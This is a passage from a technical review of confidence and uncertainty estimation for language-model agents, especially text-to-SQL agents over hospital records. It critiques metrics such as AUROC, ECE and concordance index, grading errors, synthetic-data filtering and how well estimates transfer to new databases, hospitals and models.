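According to the paper's abstract, training also substantially improved the agent's survival predictions. The concordance index, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.22 for the baseline agent and 0.32 for the untrained one. After training, it was 0.55 with the fixed schedule, 0.60 with two-phase, 0.64 with stepwise and 0.63 with adaptive.

An index of 0.32 is well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the order of the untrained agent's predictions would give about 0.68, which is higher than any trained agent achieved, and reversing the baseline's would give about 0.78. The predictions therefore contained information about survival, but in reverse order. Stoisser and colleagues say that the untrained agents relied on the wrong features, drawn from the literature. But irrelevant features would usually give an index near 0.5, so a systematic reversal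 seems more likely, such as treating a sign of high risk as a sign of long survival.

Training corrected the direction of the predictions, which helps users who take them at face value. But much of the index's rise from 0.32 to 0.63 may come from fixing this one mistake, and the trained agents' rankings are only moderately better than chance. The paper also gives no index for the zero schedule, so we can't tell whether the confidence reward was responsible. Training with only the code and judge rewards might have fixed the direction too.

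Other researchers could repeat the experiments on cancer data, because MLOmics is public, but not the experiments on proprietary data. Stoisser and colleagues promise to release their code, prompts and settings. Their abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 programme gives the same headline figures as the September 2025 version.

### Filtering synthetic training data

Developers can also use uncertainty outside the reward, to select the examples a model learns from. They often train a smaller model on text written by a larger one and discard examples with wrong answers. When the right answers are unknown, they can instead keep the examples with low uncertainty.

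Much of the same group tested this on gene perturbation. Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, asked what happens to one gene's activity in a cell when researchers suppress another gene. The possible answers are "up", "down" and "unchanged". Their method had four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one main answer and eight random samples, each with its reasoning, for about 48,000 pairs of genes.
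2. Software calculated the CoCoA score of each main answer.
3. The researchers kept the 10% with the lowest uncertainty among the "up" answers, and did the same for "down" and "unchanged".
4. They trained Qwen3-32B to reproduce the remaining 4,800 answers and their reasoning.

Filtering within each type of answer matters because the uncertainty scores are not comparable between types. Selecting the 10% with the lowest scores across all types produced data that was less accurate than a random sample.

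| Training data for Qwen3-32B | Accuracy | F1, "up" | F1, "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random 10% | 48% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| All 48,000 answers | 52% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 10% with the lowest uncertainty | 57% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Answers checked against experiments | 62% | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Training on the filtered data gave better results than training on ten times as much unfiltered data, and closed half the gap to training with experimental results. It also raised Qwen's score above the 50% scored by Gemini, the model that wrote the examples.

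The paper doesn't compare the accuracy scores in its table with those of a program that always answers "unchanged". Most genes don't respond to a given perturbation, and judging from the published figures, roughly four in five test cases are "unchanged". That program would probably be more accurate than every method in the table, but it would find none of the genes that interest a biologist. The F1 scores for "up" and "down" are therefore better evidence, and they support filtering.

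Even after filtering, only 12% of the "up" answers and 11% of the "down" answers were right, compared with 7% and 8% in the full set. Qwen apparently learned something useful despite these errors, perhaps from the reasoning or from the balance between answer types. The paper gives two different accuracies for the full set, 42% in one table and 22% in another, so it is unclear how much filtering improved the data.

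The benefit may depend on which model writes the examples. When Qwen3-32B wrote them, keeping the most certain 10% raised accuracy only from 49% to 50%, and F1 fell slightly for both "up" and "down". The researchers didn't train a model on those examples. A larger worry, whichever model writes the examples, is that filtering keeps mistakes that all the samples agree on. A model trained on the filtered examples would learn to state these mistakes confidently, and checking whether its runs agree would then be less likely to catch them. Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues suggest adding a small number of experimental results to validate the data, which would be one way to find such errors before training.

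## What the tests of confidence leave uncertain

In published tests, a model's stated confidence is consistently a weak guide to errors in its SQL. It is less certain how well other confidence estimates work, because the results vary with the grading method, the prompt, the number of questions and the database.

### Comparisons of estimators for SQL errors

*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) tested four models on two sets of general-purpose databases: Spider, which has mostly short queries, and BIRD, which has longer ones with more joins. The paper's "SQL-aware" score ignores tokens that cannot change the result, such as optional keywords, and adds the probabilities of equivalent spellings, such as `!=` and `<>`. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

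| Confidence estimate | AUROC, Spider | ECE, Spider | AUROC, BIRD | ECE, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the query | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Stated after reasoning and seeing the result | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Agreement between query results | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| All token probabilities, averaged | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| All token probabilities, multiplied | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
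| SQL-aware, averaged | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| SQL-aware, multiplied | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

Multiplying the probabilities worked better on Spider and averaging them worked better on BIRD, because multiplication gives long queries much lower scores. Hospital staff ask for both single laboratory values and complicated patient groups, so neither method is a safe default.

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, found a similar gap between self-assessment and agreement when models answered questions about a table in their prompt. On the harder of two benchmarks, self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.77, compared with 0.78 to 0.86 for methods based on agreement. One of these methods gives the model the same table in four file formats and counts matching answers. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the easier benchmark,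 where its stated confidence (0.81) did slightly better than agreement between formats (0.78).

Token probabilities look much worse in *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL* (Hasson and Guo, 2025), where they predicted which parts of a BIRD query were wrong no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). A classifier using 72 features, such as whether a column exists in the schema, reached 0.77. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier BIRD result, which concerns whole queries rather than single names, values and operators. Hasson and Guo also grade only what a query contains. They don't count a missing condition or diagnosis code as an error, so their method would miss many of the hospital-database errors described earlier.

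### Grading errors

In the Sentinel study, 34.6% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to the training questions passed EHRSQL's exact-match test, which rejects 90 when the expected answer is 90.0. A language-model judge marked 59.9% as correct. Song, Ward and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.889 for a confidence classifier trained on the exact-match grades and 0.748 for one trained on the judge's grades, although the two runs also used different hardware configurations. The classifier trained on exact-match grades may have scored higher partly because it learned to recognize answers in the wrong format, which is easier than recognizing wrong answers.

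The judge makes mistakes too. Of its 24 disagreements with the human raters, 11 were answers that it wrongly accepted and 13 were answers that it wrongly rejected. If such mistakes have nothing to do with confidence, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers graded wrong that really are right. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(a-b)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5).$$

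If every exact match is right, the raters' verdicts imply that $a$ is about 0.88 and $b$ about 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. A confidence score with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then appear to have an AUROC of only 0.76.

A judge's mistakes are more dangerous when they correlate with the agent's confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that such mistakes systematically bias the AUROC and can change which method appears best. Suppose an agent gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones with 90% confidence, and another 20 wrong ones with 50% confidence. Its AUROC is 0.75. If the judge shares the agent's misreadings and accepts the 20 confident errors, the measured AUROC rises to a perfect 1.0 and the measured accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

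This could easily happen when the judge and the agent are the same model or related ones. *SQLens* notes that models checking their own SQL tend to favour it and miss many errors. Song, Ward and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4o-mini was lenient towards its own answers, but the model could compare each answer with a reference result. Judging is harder without a reference. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites a benchmark of 2,018 expert-labelled queries on which the best models detected semantic errors with 75% accuracy.

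The best safeguard is for two people to grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts or the confidence scores. The sample should include exact matches, since a faulty query can return the right result by accident. In the Sentinel study, people checked only answers that had failed the exact match.

### Longer answers

Answer length can make confidence appear to track accuracy when it does not. Suppose the reference answer is "3.2 mmol/L" and the agent writes "The patient's last potassium value was 3.2 mmol/L". ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, gives this eight-word sentence an F1 score of only 0.40, because six of its words are not in the reference. Many studies require at least 0.5 and would mark it wrong. The sentence also has a lower total probability than "3.2 mmol/L" alone would, because it has more tokens. An uncertainty score based on total probability is therefore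 counted as having detected an error, even though the answer is correct.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures under seven grading methods, on general questions with short answers. Under word-overlap grading, using an answer's length as its uncertainty was competitive with dedicated uncertainty methods. When language models graded the answers, length ranked last. Of the grading methods, the language-model judges also agreed most closely with human ratings on 450 answers that four annotators had each rated.

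Grading by query results avoids this bias, but a difficult question may need a long query and also be easy to get wrong. Length is then a real warning sign, and it is very easy to measure. A new confidence method should therefore beat a baseline that uses only length, just as estimates made during a run should beat the step number. Comparing answers of similar length is another check. However, *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) found no clear relationship between the length of wrong queries and the confidence its system gave them.

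### The prompt behind the number

The same answer can get very different confidence scores depending on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tests this with five open models and four sets of general questions. The researchers kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and recalculated the token probabilities after different prompts.

| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC, token score | AUROC, stated confidence |
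|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

The answers are identical in both rows, but stated confidence looks better in the first and token probability looks better in the second. The better method clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction. Asking for a short answer alone removed the average advantage of stated confidence.

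Stated confidence was also sensitive to wording. It rose by 0.114 when the researchers supplied a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative. That is about twice the average difference in confidence between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, which was 0.056.

A calibration fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another. Developers should therefore record token probabilities while the agent writes its query, using the prompt it will have in practice, and recalibrate whenever they change that prompt. If the agent answered only when its score was above 0.5, it would withhold most answers at the average score in the first row and give most answers at the average score in the second.

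### Too few questions, or too many alike

If an agent gets 18 of 20 questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. This 95% interval comes from Wilson's formula, where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy, $n$ the number of questions and $z=1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The multi-omics agent was tested on only 20 tasks per database. Even with 100 questions, the confidence interval is wide. The open model in Al Attrach and colleagues' study correctly declined 69 of 100 unanswerable questions, and they give an interval of 59% to 77% for that rate.

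Even a large test can also leave accuracy uncertain when the system delivers few answers. At the strictest setting, Sentinel delivered about 63 of GPT-4o-mini's 2,101 answers (3%), and 95% of those were right. The interval for that accuracy runs from about 87% to 98%, so the test doesn't establish that these answers meet the 90% threshold.

Questions built from the same template add less information than independent questions would, because an agent that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand the rest. The 2,101 questions came from 41 templates, so Song, Ward and colleagues resampled whole templates to calculate their intervals. The interval for GPT-4o's gain over refusing every question is about three times as wide as it would be if the questions were independent. In effect, the test contained roughly 200 independent questions. The same problem arises when many questions concern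 the same patient or hospital.

### Bins

The number of bins affects the expected calibration error (ECE), even when the answers stay the same. The earlier agent gave 95% confidence to six right answers and 85% to four wrong ones. With ten bins of equal width, its ECE is 0.37. With five, all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE drops to 0.31, because the slight underconfidence in the right answers cancels part of the overconfidence in the wrong ones.

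Narrow bins have the opposite problem, which is noise. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives ten answers with 80% confidence, the share of correct answers will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average.

Smoothing methods avoid fixed bins, but their results also need checking. For GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence, Voss reports an ECE of 0.300 with ten bins and 0.638 with smoothing. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the model's average confidence of 95.5% and accuracy of 65.6%, so it may be a software error. But in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changing the ECE method changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027, about a tenth of the effect of changing the prompt.

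Researchers can make an ECE easier to interpret by stating the bins, showing how many answers fall in each, and simulating the ECE that a perfectly calibrated agent would get on a test of the same size.

### New databases, hospitals and models

Confidence estimates often get worse when the questions or the database change. Somov and Tutubalina added an error filter to several text-to-SQL models and tested them on EHRSQL and on PAUQ, a corrected version of Spider. They split PAUQ in three ways, so that the test set contained new databases, new query templates or queries longer than those in the training data. The table shows the share of all questions with a correct query before and after filtering.

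| Test | T5-3B, before | T5-3B, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRSQL, same hospital database | 71% | 63% | 54% | 44% |
| PAUQ, new databases | 71% | 27% | 77% | 19% |
| PAUQ, new query templates | 74% | 40% | 86% | 1% |
| PAUQ, longer queries | 28% | 11% | 66% | 3% |

The filter caught most errors in every test, but on PAUQ it also rejected many or nearly all of the correct queries. The researchers had fitted it to a sample of questions from each new setting, so a small amount of local data may not make up for a poor ranking. EHRSQL and PAUQ also differ in other ways, and the filter did better on EHRSQL partly because it caught that dataset's unanswerable questions more readily than wrong queries.

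The classifier by Hasson and Guo deteriorated less. Its AUROC was 0.77 on databases it had seen in training and 0.69 on three new ones. When it was trained only on 453 synthetic databases, its AUROC on those three was 0.66. For column names, the AUROC fell from 0.57 to 0.45, which is worse than chance.

Harder questions can have the same effect as a new database. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, measured a Qwen model's confidence on multiple-choice medical questions. On US licensing-exam questions, where the model was 72% accurate, the AUROC was 0.78. On specialist questions, where it was 15% accurate, the AUROC was 0.51. None of five corrections improved this by more than 0.001. Searching medical texts helped most on the specialist questions, raising accuracy by 11 points, but the model's confidence on those questions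 would have been little use for deciding when to search.

Replacing the model is another kind of shift. She and colleagues also tested five models from 2026 on 200 of the licensing questions. All were between 87% and 96% accurate, but the AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.46 to 0.87. These values are imprecise because each model made only 8 to 26 errors, but a hospital still has good reason to retest its threshold after a model upgrade.

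Evidence on how well confidence estimates transfer between hospitals comes from mortality predictors, not language models. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 eICU hospitals. Its method produces a set of possible outcomes that should include the true one for 90% of patients, with separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular recorded measurement. When the researchers pooled the test hospitals, the separate thresholds brought coverage for the worse-served group closer to 90% for all three predictors. When they evaluated each hospital separately, the improvement was smaller for two predictors, and the third did slightly worse than without the separate thresholds.

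Pooling hides such failures because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the true outcome is in the set for 85% of patients at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure meets the 90% target, although the first hospital falls below it and the second is above it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested ten language models on clinical questions from 11 specialties and found that overall figures also hid important differences in reliability.

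None of the studies of hospital-database agents described here fitted a confidence estimate at one hospital and tested it unchanged at another. Song, Ward and colleagues trained Sentinel separately for each agent on MIMIC-III, and they propose testing it next on eICU.

### A minimum report

A study of confidence in this area should report at least six things.

| Item | What to give | Mistake it prevents |
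|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy before any filtering, with the grading rule and a human check of the grades | Mistaking a strict filter for an accurate agent |
| Risk-coverage curve | The error rate at each level of coverage, with the number of answers | Judging a method by one favourable point |
| Calibration measure | ECE with its bins, or a Brier score beside that of a constant guess | Treating a good ranking as a probability |
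| Refuse-everything baseline | The score of a system that declines every question | Crediting a method for refusals that need no method |
| Threshold fixed in advance | The rule or separate data that set the threshold | Choosing the threshold that happens to suit the test |
| Intervals | 95% intervals that resample whole templates, patients or hospitals | Reading chance differences as improvements |

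If the agent can search or ask instead of refusing, the baselines should also include always searching and always asking. She and colleagues picked the best threshold using the test questions, which favours the confidence-based method. Even so, the best threshold for the specialist questions sent every one of them to the search, so using confidence was no better than always searching.

The report should also give the full prompt and the versions of the model and database, since changing any of them can invalidate the threshold. For multi-step agents, Lin and colleagues show that the report also needs to give calibration for each step.
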